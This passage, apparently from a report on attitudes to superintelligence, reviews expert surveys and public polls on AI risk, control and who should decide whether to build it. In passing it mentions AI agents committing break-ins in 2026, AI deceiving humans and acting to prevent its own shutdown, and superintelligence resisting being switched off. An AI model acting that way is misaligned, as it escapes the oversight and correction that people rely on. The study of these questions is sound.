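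Researchers at New York University later ran experiments of this type. Debaters who had read a story argued over questions about it, and judges who had not read it chose between two answers. The judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate, and 74 per cent of the time when they heard only a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

A developer would find this result encouraging and try to improve the method. A legislator might focus on the 16 per cent of questions that people misjudged. If people misjudge one question in six about a short story, they may do much worse with a superintelligence's plan for a national power grid, especially when the debaters are more persuasive than any human. The same experiment can therefore help people build superintelligence or decide whether to build it, depending on what its sponsor would do with a bad result. A social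 scientist considering such a project could ask beforehand which result, if any, would lead the company to stop.

### The missing technical knowledge

Many engineers would object, with some justification, that none of these scholars can tell whether superintelligence is possible or how dangerous it would be. A sociologist can't say whether a method of control will work, and O'Sullivan's remarks about slipping dates show the risk when a critic of forecasts starts making them. Legg's complaint that scholars judge AI by what it could do a year ago also has some basis.

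Much of the risk from superintelligence comes partly from the organisations that build it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had seen damage to the rubber seals on earlier flights. Each time the shuttle returned safely, they and their managers became a little more used to the damage, until they considered it an acceptable risk. NASA had plenty of technical knowledge, but it took a sociologist to describe how a careful organisation came to approve the launch. AI companies could likewise come to accept misbehaviour in their systems if it kept happening without serious harm.

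Forecasts of catastrophe from AI also depend on guesses about how people will behave. Bostrom's proposed pause after AGI requires a company to stop, and engineers have no special insight into whether one would. Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 per cent chance of catastrophe must reflect some view on this, whether or not he worked it out separately.

The human sciences can also identify unstated assumptions in the debate. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil examined 81 peer-reviewed papers to find those behind fears that AI could destroy humanity, such as the picture of AI as an independent agent that wants power. Identifying an assumption shows others what they would have to check, but it doesn't refute the assumption. The break-ins by OpenAI's agents in 2026 make independent action look much less far-fetched.

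Sometimes a rough estimate of the risk is enough to show that a company's interests conflict with everyone else's. In the example of the company and the $200 trillion catastrophe, the company gains on average as long as the chance of disaster is below about 67 per cent, but the world gains only if it is below about 5 per cent. Between those figures, the company has a reason to build something the rest of the world has a reason to stop, and Amodei's whole range falls there. An enthusiast could answer that a superintelligence would bring far more than $10 trillion in benefits. That may be so, but computer scientists have no special authority on how much the benefits are worth or who would get them.

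## How technical and non-technical scholars differ

Few researchers have checked the common assumption that engineers and philosophers see superintelligence differently. Some have compared what the two groups publish. Others have surveyed AI researchers, or asked an AI company's staff and the public the same questions. They mostly asked about dangers, forecasts and who should be in charge. Only one of the surveys offered "We should never build AGI" as an answer.

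### Two literatures on the ethics of AGI

In 2021 Ross Graham, prompted partly by Evans's work on genetic engineering, published a study of academic writing about AGI. In 2019 Graham had searched Engineering Village, a database of more than 20 million technical articles, and PhilPapers, a philosophy archive, for works on ethics that mentioned AGI, superintelligence or "high-level machine intelligence". Removing duplicates, unpublished work and three irrelevant articles left 81 articles and books, of which 38 came from the engineering database, 39 from the philosophy database and 4 from both.

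Graham read all the works, labelled each passage that took an ethical position, and gradually merged the labels into broader debates. Graham counted a work as supporting a view if at least one paragraph argued for it.

Both groups of authors treated preventing extinction as the main ethical problem and thought that people owe a lot to future generations. They also wanted a better understanding of consciousness, since a conscious machine could suffer.

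Technical and non-technical scholars disagreed about who should be in charge. Technical authors feared that frightened voters would push politicians, who mostly don't understand the technology either, into short-sighted decisions. These authors wanted technical experts to have more authority, though some would combine this with democratic control. One wrote that scientists, "due to their high intelligence", are well equipped to give the public persuasive justifications. Authors in the philosophy database saw no reason to think that engineers would handle power more responsibly than anyone else. They also doubted that anybody could be an expert on a machine that didn't exist yet, and preferred slower decisions with wider participation.

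Technical authors wanted help from experts in other fields, including sociology, psychology and even art, but consulting a wider range of experts is different from holding a public vote. Companies that ask philosophers for advice are similarly consulting more kinds of experts rather than the public.

Graham correctly predicted the split over governance but was wrong about moral reasoning. Evans had found that scientists tended to judge acts by their consequences, and Graham expected the same of technical authors on AGI, but they relied on moral rules more than the philosophers did. They were also more willing to believe that an AGI could discover moral facts. Someone who expects a machine to settle ethical questions has less reason to consult philosophers or voters before building it.

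A serious weakness of the study is that Graham sorted works by database instead of by their authors' training. For the technical side, Graham quotes a 2012 paper on how poorly patience suits human nature, by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, who is a philosopher. Armstrong is also the lead author of a 2014 paper on how little experts know about future AI, which Graham quotes for the philosophical side.

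Graham also interpreted all the works alone. A second reader who didn't know the prediction about governance would have made the finding much more convincing. The works date from 2019 or earlier, when AGI was a specialist interest and its critics had little reason to write about its ethics.

A team that included Dafoe surveyed 524 researchers who had published at two leading AI conferences, and the results fit Graham's picture to some extent. The researchers placed a lot of trust in international and scientific organisations, but people can trust scientific bodies without wanting to exclude the public.

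Graham also cites an older contrast, from a survey that Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller ran in 2012 and 2013 and published as *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Participants had to suppose that machines would one day match humans in most jobs, then divide 100 per cent among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. On average, a "theoretical" group gave 21 per cent to an extremely bad outcome and a "technical" group gave 7 per cent. (Graham describes these figures as shares of respondents, but they are average probabilities.)

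The threefold difference in worry between the "theoretical" and "technical" groups may have had more to do with an interest in AGI than with training in philosophy. The "theoretical" group combined people from a conference on the philosophy of AI with people from conferences on AGI, many of whom build software. The "technical" group consisted of members of the Greek AI association and some of the most cited authors in the field.

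### What worries AI researchers

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger survey from University College London (UCL). The researchers collected 43,325 AI papers posted online between January 2020 and February 2024, identified 165,226 authors, and emailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random, in the summer of 2024. They analysed 4,260 replies, about 4.3 per cent of those invited. Their reported response rate of 7.6 per cent counts everybody who started the questionnaire. The questionnaire was in English, and 77 per cent of respondents worked in universities or research organisations. Some of the papers were by social scientists who study AI, so even this sample was not purely technical.

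One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The UCL team sorted 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning up to three to each answer. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse at 9.9, misinformation at 8.8 and jobs at 7.1. Existential risk was at 3.4 per cent. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, who did most of the sorting, calls the result a corrective to media hype about extinction.

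The result shows that the most famous doomsayers' main worry is not the field's. It doesn't show that researchers think catastrophe is unlikely. A researcher might put the chance of human extinction at 10 per cent and still name online fraud, which is already happening, as their main worry. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers for probabilities instead, and roughly 40 per cent of them gave a catastrophic outcome more than a 10 per cent chance. O'Donovan and colleagues object that this survey treats researchers as if they could see into the future. That is a fair objection to using the numbers as forecasts, but they are still evidence of what researchers believe.

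The ranking also depends on how finely the team divided the answers. The team counted "alignment and control" (4.0 per cent), "advanced AI" (2.0) and "disempowerment" (1.0) separately from existential risk. Together the four categories make up as much as 10.4 per cent of the answers, about the same as malicious use. But malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use together account for nearly a quarter, so worries about what people do with AI would still come first.

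The researchers' view of AGI is more relevant to whether anyone should build superintelligence. Of those surveyed, 51 per cent agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24 per cent disagreed and the rest did neither. The questionnaire didn't define AGI, so they may have had different machines in mind. Those who thought AGI inevitable were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, and saw more benefits than risks, according to Tech Brew (2025). Yet 5 per cent of them named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1 per cent of those who didn't think AGI inevitable. Hype was the main worry of 2 per cent of the first group and 10 per cent of the second.

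The same group is both keener on speed and more afraid. Different people within the group may hold these two views, but one person can also hold both if they expect the technology to arrive regardless, as Legg does.

But researchers can expect AGI without making it a priority. In another survey, which O'Donovan and colleagues mention in passing, 77 per cent of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI directly. This is some evidence that the companies racing to build AGI lack the support of most of the profession, although respondents weren't asked whether the companies should stop.

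### What AI researchers think of the public

*Visions, values, voices* (2025), the first report by the team at the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, concludes that researchers want the public involved "downstream, not upstream". They think people should have a say in how society uses a technology, but not in what researchers develop. Whether to build superintelligence is an upstream question, because it is about what to develop.

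The report also finds that researchers tend to hold a "deficit model" of the public, the belief that people distrust a technology because they don't understand it. University and company researchers were about equally likely to agree that most people don't understand the risks of AI and that computer scientists are best placed to understand them. This supports Graham's finding with a far larger and more recent sample. About four people (0.1 per cent of answers) gave lack of public involvement as their main worry.

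Two-thirds of researchers thought that people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' effects, and most thought that industry has too much influence over research priorities. They also considered it more important for society to debate AI's risks than its benefits. They want AI to reflect human values, but ignore social science research, which contains much of the evidence about those values.

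Researchers are far more hopeful about AI than the public. Eighty-seven per cent of the researchers thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, compared with 57 per cent of respondents to a 2023 British government survey. Fewer than 1 per cent of researchers thought AI could have no positive effect on people's lives, compared with 36 per cent of the British public. Yet both groups most often chose the same three harms from a list: disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was less contact between people.

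The comparison is between researchers from 92 countries surveyed in 2024 and residents of Britain surveyed a year earlier. O'Donovan and colleagues found that British researchers didn't differ much from the rest, which partly addresses this mismatch. They couldn't rule out that optimistic researchers were more willing to fill in a questionnaire about AI.

People can also be both hopeful and fearful about AI. In another study they describe, Bao, Calice and Brossard sorted people by how much risk and how much benefit they saw in AI. About 41 per cent of AI scientists saw a lot of both, compared with 21 per cent of the public. Sceptics made up 9.5 per cent of the scientists and 25.3 per cent of the public. Asking everyone to be for or against AI would misrepresent the largest group of scientists, who see both high risk and high benefit.

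### Knowing the arguments

AI researchers may disagree about catastrophe partly because many have never read the arguments that AI could cause one. Field (2025) tested this idea in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe). The 111 participants had experience or graduate training in machine learning, and most were academics. About one in ten of the people Field emailed replied.

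Field asked respondents how well they knew four ideas from AI safety research. Forty-seven per cent knew the alignment problem well or fairly well. Only 23 per cent knew "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. Twenty-one per cent knew "instrumental convergence", the idea that machines with quite different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. Just 8 per cent knew "coherent extrapolated volition", a proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed.

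Field's detailed results show that more experts had heard of instrumental convergence than the 21 per cent given in the abstract, though the others knew little about it. Even so, 63 per cent knew at most the name. Instrumental convergence is one of the basic reasons for thinking that a superintelligence might resist being switched off, so many experts who reject the argument may be rejecting a version from films.

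Respondents' opinions formed two clusters. Some saw AI as a tool that people can control, others as an agent that might acquire drives of its own. Field also asked them to rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and gives these averages by occupation:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
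| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Academics' and industry staff's average ratings differ by less than half a point on all nine statements in the survey, while safety researchers' averages are often more than a point away from both. But every average for safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them responded. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship programme that funded the study, so it isn't surprising that they knew the programme's vocabulary and shared its concerns.

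Across all respondents, people who knew instrumental convergence better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for roughly 5 per cent of the variation in that opinion. The gap looks larger on whether we can always turn off a badly behaved AI. Of those who knew scalable oversight, 15 per cent thought we can, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

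Field also ran a small experiment in which respondents read one of four passages, chosen at random, and then rated the statements again. The passages included an explanation of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell and, for comparison, a magazine article that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not enough to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Still, the result doesn't support the hope that sceptics will change their minds once they see the arguments. People who already worry about AI may simply read more about its dangers.

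Field also asked when people should build AGI, with "never" among the four answers. Safety researchers mostly wanted it "eventually, but not soon", and industry staff were more divided. Those who answered "soon" gave the statement about turning off AIs an average score of 3.4, compared with 1.8 among those who answered "never". People therefore seem to disagree about building AGI partly because they disagree about whether people could stop it afterwards. Evidence can help with the second disagreement. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 came after this survey, so it would be worth asking the same people again.

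### Inside a frontier company

In August 2026 Anthropic asked its own staff and American adults what they expected of AI. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91 per cent of staff and 39 per cent of adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by then, compared with 5 per cent of American workers.

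A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), describes the method in more detail. The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults from an opt-in online panel and weighted their answers to match the population. The company polled 1,334 employees from all its departments and did not weight their answers. Adults could answer "don't know", and the analysis excluded the 12 to 21 per cent who did so on each question. Including them would have lowered the 39 per cent figure to between 31 and 34 per cent. When Morning Consult surveyed a new sample in September, the figure had risen to 44 per cent.

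The two groups agreed quite closely about what AI could already do. In both, people who expected AI to take over more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. The staff differ mainly in expecting AI to improve faster and save more time, and they don't seem to have a special theory of the economy.

Sacher and colleagues point to experience as a likely reason. Among Americans who use AI at work, 26 per cent said that it cuts the time a task takes to a quarter or less, compared with 59 per cent of Anthropic staff. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Someone who directs such agents all day has seen AI do things that most people haven't seen it do.

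But there are other explanations. People who expect a lot from AI are more likely to apply for a job at Anthropic, and employees presumably gain if investors share their expectations. The staff sample also includes lawyers and salespeople, so it isn't a sample of engineers. Comparing Anthropic's lawyers with lawyers elsewhere would show much more clearly whether the employer makes the difference.

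People can also expect AI to become very capable and still want to slow its development. Sacher and colleagues measured what people think AI will be able to do. Some of the company's employees signed the July 2026 appeal for help with a slowdown.

### Discipline, employer or familiarity

Familiarity with the arguments seems to be the best of the three explanations for worries about catastrophe, though not a strong one. An employer's influence looks small in Field's results, and Karanam found that about the same share of academic and industry researchers put existential risk first. In UCL's results, industry researchers more often thought that the public worries too much. They were also slightly more likely to name hype or jobs as their main worry, and less likely to name the environment. These differences are modest, but "industry" here means any company that employs AI researchers, so frontier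 companies could still be unusual.

The employer probably matters more for forecasts. The gap between 39 and 91 per cent is far larger than any gap the UCL team found between universities and companies, although it compares a company's staff with the general public, not with other researchers.

Discipline most plausibly explains the disagreement over who should decide. Graham found this disagreement between the technical and non-technical literatures, and the AI researchers UCL surveyed had about the same faith in computer scientists wherever they worked. But UCL surveyed almost nobody outside AI research, so sociologists might have just as much faith in their own discipline.

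Surveys can easily make an effect of knowing the arguments for catastrophe look like an effect of professional training. Suppose that 60 per cent of philosophers and 20 per cent of engineers know these arguments, and that in both professions half of those who know them are worried, as are a tenth of those who don't. Then 34 per cent of philosophers are worried (0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 10) and 18 per cent of engineers (0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 10). A survey that didn't record whether people knew the arguments would find philosophers almost twice as likely to be worried, even though training in philosophy made no difference.

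The explanation matters when setting up a panel on superintelligence. If engineers and philosophers disagree because some are more familiar with the subject, a good briefing should bring them closer together. If the cause is their discipline, they will still disagree afterwards, and the panel's verdict will depend largely on who its members are.

These studies can't settle how technical and non-technical scholars differ, because none surveyed computer scientists, historians, sociologists and theologians using the same questions. A better study would sample all four groups from the same universities, include staff from frontier AI companies, and record what each person had read. Researchers would need to follow the participants for several years to learn whether reading changes people's opinions or their opinions determine what they read. They should also ask participants directly whether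 anyone should build superintelligence.

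## What opinion polls show

Surveys of AI researchers leave out almost everyone who would have to live with a superintelligence. Pollsters have asked the wider public many times, mostly in the United States and mostly about AI in general, and the answers are steady. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. Sixty-four per cent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly. In a July poll by YouGov, the figures were 63 and 2 per cent. Pew Research Center has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 38 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in 2023, and was 52 per cent again in June 2026, although AI had advanced greatly in between.

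Someone can think AI is moving too fast because of fake videos or electricity bills and have no opinion about superintelligence. In a few polls about superintelligence itself, most respondents opposed building it now, but the size of the majority depends a lot on the other answers offered.

### Questions about superintelligence itself

Four surveys of Americans come closest to asking whether anyone should build superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) summarises the earliest, which the communications firm Bryson Gillette conducted. The next is in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) by the AI Policy Institute, an American group that polls on AI policy. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a second Bryson Gillette survey, and *Building an unpopular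 world* (Teslo, 2026) describes one by the polling firm Blue Rose Research.

| Survey | Sample | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | 2,000 adults | How people should develop "superhuman AI", if at all | 64% never or not until proven safe and controllable; 5% as quickly as possible |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Whether companies should have to show that they can control smarter-than-human AI before they build it | 82% agree, 8% disagree |
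| Mousicos (Bryson Gillette), September 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Companies building superintelligent AI | 58% oppose |
| Teslo (Blue Rose Research), November 2026 | Just over 2,000 adults | Pushing a button to stop AI from advancing | 58% would |
| Same survey | Same | Living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% reject it |
| Same survey | Same | Whether superintelligent AI agents should exist | 45% want none |

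The 64 per cent in the 2025 survey combines two groups. Bryson Gillette's full report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), shows that 30 per cent thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, which leaves about 34 per cent who would allow it after proof of safety. Adding the two together is a fair way to measure opposition to building it now. But the firm also classed 16 per cent as "bought in" to development under current conditions. A company could add those to the 34 per cent and announce, just as truthfully, that half of Americans want superhuman AI as long as it's safe.

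The institute describes the 5 per cent who want development as quickly as possible as supporters of the status quo. The 16 per cent who are "bought in" also include people who would leave development to normal business processes, which is arguably closer to what is happening now. Both figures are small minorities, so the companies lack public support for what they are doing whichever one is used.

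Respondents to the 2025 survey first read a description of superhuman AI. It was fairly balanced in mentioning both "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks", but it also included the claim that many researchers think superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, with no sceptic's view. Most respondents probably had little other information on which to base their answers.

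Some respondents may also have misunderstood the questions. The firm asked whether each of six risks, including human extinction, was a good or bad reason not to develop superhuman AI. Between 61 and 66 per cent called each one a good reason, and between 22 and 24 per cent called it a bad one. Some perhaps chose "bad" because extinction is bad, since it seems unlikely that almost a quarter of Americans consider it a bad reason not to develop a technology. The survey therefore shows whether people are worried more reliably than it shows which risks worry them most.

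Opposition was 64 per cent in the earlier Bryson Gillette survey and 58 per cent in the later one. The difference may not mean that opposition fell, because the earlier survey sampled all adults and let them choose to wait for proof, while the later one sampled registered voters and asked about companies building the technology. In the later survey, 61 per cent expected humans to keep little or no control of a superintelligence.

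Unusually, the Blue Rose survey asked about futures that AI companies would regard as a success. Sixty-five per cent opposed a world without work, 20 per cent welcomed it and the rest were unsure. Sixty-eight per cent wanted humans to make all major decisions. Teslo concludes that Americans reject AI "gone right" as well as AI gone wrong, and that the companies are asking people to risk extinction for a future they don't want. The results fit Häggström's suspicion that most readers would recoil from Bostrom's utopia, and make it harder to defend a calculation in which success is worth almost any risk.

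Teslo's conclusion goes a little too far, though. A person can refuse to live in a world run by superintelligent AI and still want one to work on cancer under human direction. People who oppose a world without work may value being needed, or may just doubt that anyone would replace their wages.

Fifty-eight per cent would push the button to stop AI from advancing, which would presumably prevent superintelligence, but only 45 per cent wanted no superintelligent agents. At least 13 per cent of respondents would therefore stop AI without ruling out superintelligent agents. They may object more to the speed of AI development, or to the people in charge of it, than to superintelligent agents themselves.

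People don't value all the promised benefits equally. In the 2025 survey, 83 per cent considered curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI, but only 58 per cent considered "ending disease, aging, and death" a good reason to develop superhuman AI. Bostrom argues for building superintelligence soon mainly because ending ageing would lengthen lives, which is the less popular of the two benefits.

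### How "ban", "pause" and "regulate" change the majority

Fox News publishes its polls with a warning that the wording and order of questions can influence the results. The AI Policy Institute tested this by offering likely voters the same policy against different alternatives. The three policies were a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, until research proves them safe; mandatory safety standards, including safeguards against AI that evades human control; and no regulation, with users responsible for anything illegal they did with AI.

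Other surveys asked about a ban and about regulation separately. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* asked the American public about AI that could have experiences. Such AI raises the moral questions from the earlier philosophical debate, but it isn't the same as superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute asked about several approaches to "advanced AI", and people could support more than one.

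The first of these surveys, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), appeared the year before the AI Policy Institute's tests, which matters when comparing their results.

| Policy | Alternative offered | For the policy | Against it, or for the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's | No regulation | 63% | 17% |
| The same ban | Mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% |
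| Ban on local data centres | Data centres with no AI rules | 57% | 21% |
| The same ban | Data centres with AI safeguards | 38% | 47% |
| Ban on AI with subjective experience | None | 31% | 41% |
| Immediate regulation of such AI | None | 66% | Not given |
| Immediate pause on advanced AI until proven safe | None | 64% | Not given |
| Slow, heavily regulated development | None | 73% | 12% |

The wording changed support for the ban on more powerful systems by 42 points, ten times the survey's margin of error of 4.2 points. This can happen without anyone changing their mind. In a group of 100 voters, for example, 20 might rank a ban first, then standards, then no rules. Another 50 might rank standards first, then a ban, then no rules. Twenty might rank standards first, then no rules, then a ban, and the last ten no rules first, then standards, then a ban. These voters would choose a ban over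 no rules by 70 to 30, but standards over a ban by 80 to 20. A campaigner could therefore report that 70 per cent of them back a ban, while a company could report that 80 per cent reject one.

In the same survey, 82 per cent agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. Yet only 21 per cent chose a temporary ban with a similar condition over standards. One reason for the gap is that people tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements when nobody offers an alternative. The ban would also have covered every system more powerful than today's, including many that aren't smarter than humans. The standards were meant to stop AI from evading human control, so some people may have chosen them as a less drastic way to prevent the same disaster. The survey doesn't show whether standards could do that, which is a technical question.

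When polls offer slowing AI development as an option, it tends to be the most popular answer. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll from September, gave adults four options for what American AI companies should do. Thirty per cent wanted the companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), from the same month, reports that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it, although most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

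Two months later, 58 per cent told Blue Rose that they would push a button to stop AI. If opinion hadn't changed, that would include everyone in Quinnipiac's "stop" group and about three in five of those who preferred to slow down (28 of the 47 percentage points). So the CBS and Blue Rose results don't necessarily conflict. Many people seem to want a slower pace, but would choose a complete stop over letting the companies carry on as they are.

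Support for a proposal in a poll may depend on how many backers are mentioned in the question. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, compare two American polls from 2023 on the Future of Life Institute's call for a six-month pause. YouGov found between 58 and 61 per cent in favour, depending on the framing. The research group Rethink Priorities changed "more than 1,000" technology leaders to "some" when describing the signatories, and estimated support at 51 per cent. The polls may also have differed in other ways, so the wording may not explain the whole gap.

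The condition "until proven safe" attracts large majorities partly because people with different aims can accept it, including both those who expect proof next year and those who think proof is impossible. Support for it is therefore weak evidence of support for a permanent ban, which Sanders and Casar have proposed. It is much better evidence that people don't want companies to build superintelligence before they know whether they can control it.

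### Whether creating AI is wrong in itself

A University of Wisconsin survey appears to contradict the polls on superintelligence. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) asked 2,519 adults in October 2025 whether it is wrong to create AI "regardless of the potential benefits". Only 26.5 per cent agreed, 49.5 per cent disagreed and 24 per cent did neither.

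But the survey was about ordinary AI. Its introduction gave self-driving cars, face recognition and music recommendations as examples, and didn't mention machines that surpass people at nearly everything. The statement is also so strong that someone who thinks AI is acceptable when the benefits outweigh the risks would disagree with it. That person could still oppose superintelligence because they think its risks are too high.

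Over a quarter of respondents agreed that it is wrong to create even this kind of AI. Only days earlier, 30 per cent of respondents to a Bryson Gillette poll had said that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. The polls used different samples, so nobody knows how far the two groups overlap. If they overlap a lot, many of the people who said "never" object to AI as such, and proof that a superintelligence was safe would probably not change their minds.

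The Wisconsin team also asked the opposite question, whether it would be irresponsible not to create AI, given its potential benefits. About 36 per cent agreed and 34 per cent disagreed. Neither a moral ban nor a moral duty to build has majority support, even for ordinary AI. Most people's answer seems to depend on consequences and conditions, as the popularity of "until proven safe" suggests. Fifty-nine per cent nevertheless expected the use of AI in science and technology to cross boundaries that nobody should cross.

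### Who people think should decide

There is much more agreement that AI companies shouldn't decide alone. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74 per cent had little or no trust in their leaders. When CBS News (2026) asked American adults in May what companies are trying to achieve by encouraging people to use AI, 78 per cent thought they wanted more power for themselves, although 71 per cent also thought they wanted scientific and medical advances. The AI Policy Institute's respondents preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62 to 24 per cent.

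In December 2025, eight in ten registered voters told Fox News that they favoured a careful approach to AI, but *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports little agreement on who should regulate it. Politicians are not an obvious choice, since in Labow's figures 39 per cent of adults trusted neither party on AI, while 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more and 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more.

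Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey asked who should determine "whether and how" to develop advanced AI. International scientific organisations came first, national regulators a very close second, independent scientific organisations third and AI companies fourth. The question combined two decisions, so the result doesn't necessarily show that people want experts and regulators to make both. A voter could want scientists to decide how to build a superintelligence safely and the public to decide whether to build it.

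The Wisconsin survey gives some support for dividing the decision between scientists and the public. Respondents had to divide future public debate about AI policy between science and the public's values, and on average they gave 57 per cent to science and 42 per cent to values.

The 2025 survey also grouped people by their scores on a test of what AI can already do. Those with low scores most often wanted the companies to decide, while those with high scores preferred scientific organisations and were keener on strict regulation. The institute presents this as a sign that knowledge makes people want tighter safeguards. But the test included questions on whether AI can deceive humans and act to prevent its own shutdown. People who had read alarming news about AI would get these right, so the test partly measured whether people had come across reasons to worry. People who called themselves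 experts or often used AI were more open to company involvement, much like those with low scores.

The most direct support for a public decision comes from a September 2026 poll of 1,502 registered voters. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that Democrats and Republicans agreed that the American public, not billionaires in Silicon Valley, should decide the future of AI. Hardly anyone would choose billionaires, so the comparison made it easy to favour the public. The result also leaves open whether the public should decide through Congress, a referendum or a citizens' assembly.

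### How much voters care

The same voters ranked AI last of 13 issues they cared about. The poll was for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, who had run for Congress and become a target of the AI industry. The organisation would surely have preferred a higher ranking, so this result is easier to believe than the one about billionaires.

A large majority can have little influence on an election if few of its members vote on the issue. For example, suppose 60 of every 100 voters oppose superintelligence and 20 support it, but only 2 per cent of opponents and 10 per cent of supporters would choose a candidate because of it. Opposing superintelligence would then win a candidate 1.2 votes per 100 voters, and supporting it would win two. The candidate would gain by siding with the minority, even without campaign money from companies.

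A ranking can also understate concern. Someone who puts jobs or the cost of living first may be worried partly about how AI will affect them. How important voters consider AI can also change quickly, and 74 per cent of the AI Policy Institute's respondents expected it to become a more important political issue. Still, a legislator reading these polls in 2026 would conclude that most constituents want AI controlled but that few are likely to vote against a politician who fails to control it.

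### China and other countries

American polls don't measure opinion in other countries, and the best international evidence is about regulating AI, not about superintelligence. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Each country's sample had at least 2,000 people and was matched to the population by age, gender and education. Support for regulating AI was strong in all seven countries, and among the highest in China.

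The researchers then showed people pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. Each proposal combined a goal (safety or innovation), an authority (government or companies) and a level (national or international). Because the combinations varied, the researchers could work out how much each feature affected people's choices. Across all seven countries, people chose proposals that put safety first about 12 percentage points more often than those that favored innovation. The preferences for government over companies and for international over national rules were about a quarter as large.

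Chinese respondents also leaned towards safety, but the difference was small enough that chance could explain it. They preferred government control to company control, and national rules to international ones. Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules. These results are discouraging for a treaty, which would need China and the United States most. But none of the proposals was to leave a system unbuilt, and people who prefer national rules for AI in the workplace might think differently about a machine that could endanger every country.

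Brazilians slightly preferred that companies regulate themselves, and people in India and South Africa had no clear preference. Across the sample, people with high incomes, a good education and professional jobs favoured safety less strongly than others. Most officials and executives who would negotiate over superintelligence belong to that group, so their views may be a poor guide to what people in their countries want.

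Chinese evidence on stopping AI is older and weaker. In April 2024, Corvino and Li surveyed 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities. Thirty-five per cent supported a worldwide pause of at least six months on large AI systems, and 43 per cent opposed it. Eighty per cent expected AI to do more good than harm, and only 17 per cent thought it could threaten the human race. Even so, 85 per cent wanted the Chinese government to regulate AI, so regulation was far more popular than a pause in this survey too.

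An earlier Chinese survey, *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023), examined reactions to the institute's letter. According to Corvino and Li, 27 per cent supported a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, and about 6 per cent more chose a pause on all research into large models. Ninety-one per cent supported compulsory rules on ethics, safety and governance for large models used in social services.

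Students at two elite universities don't represent the Chinese public, and both surveys predate the AI agents of 2026. Corvino and Li also warn that people in an authoritarian state may give the answers they think the government wants. Of the findings, support for government regulation would be the most likely to be inflated in this way. Their respondents were anonymous but had to supply an account name to be paid.

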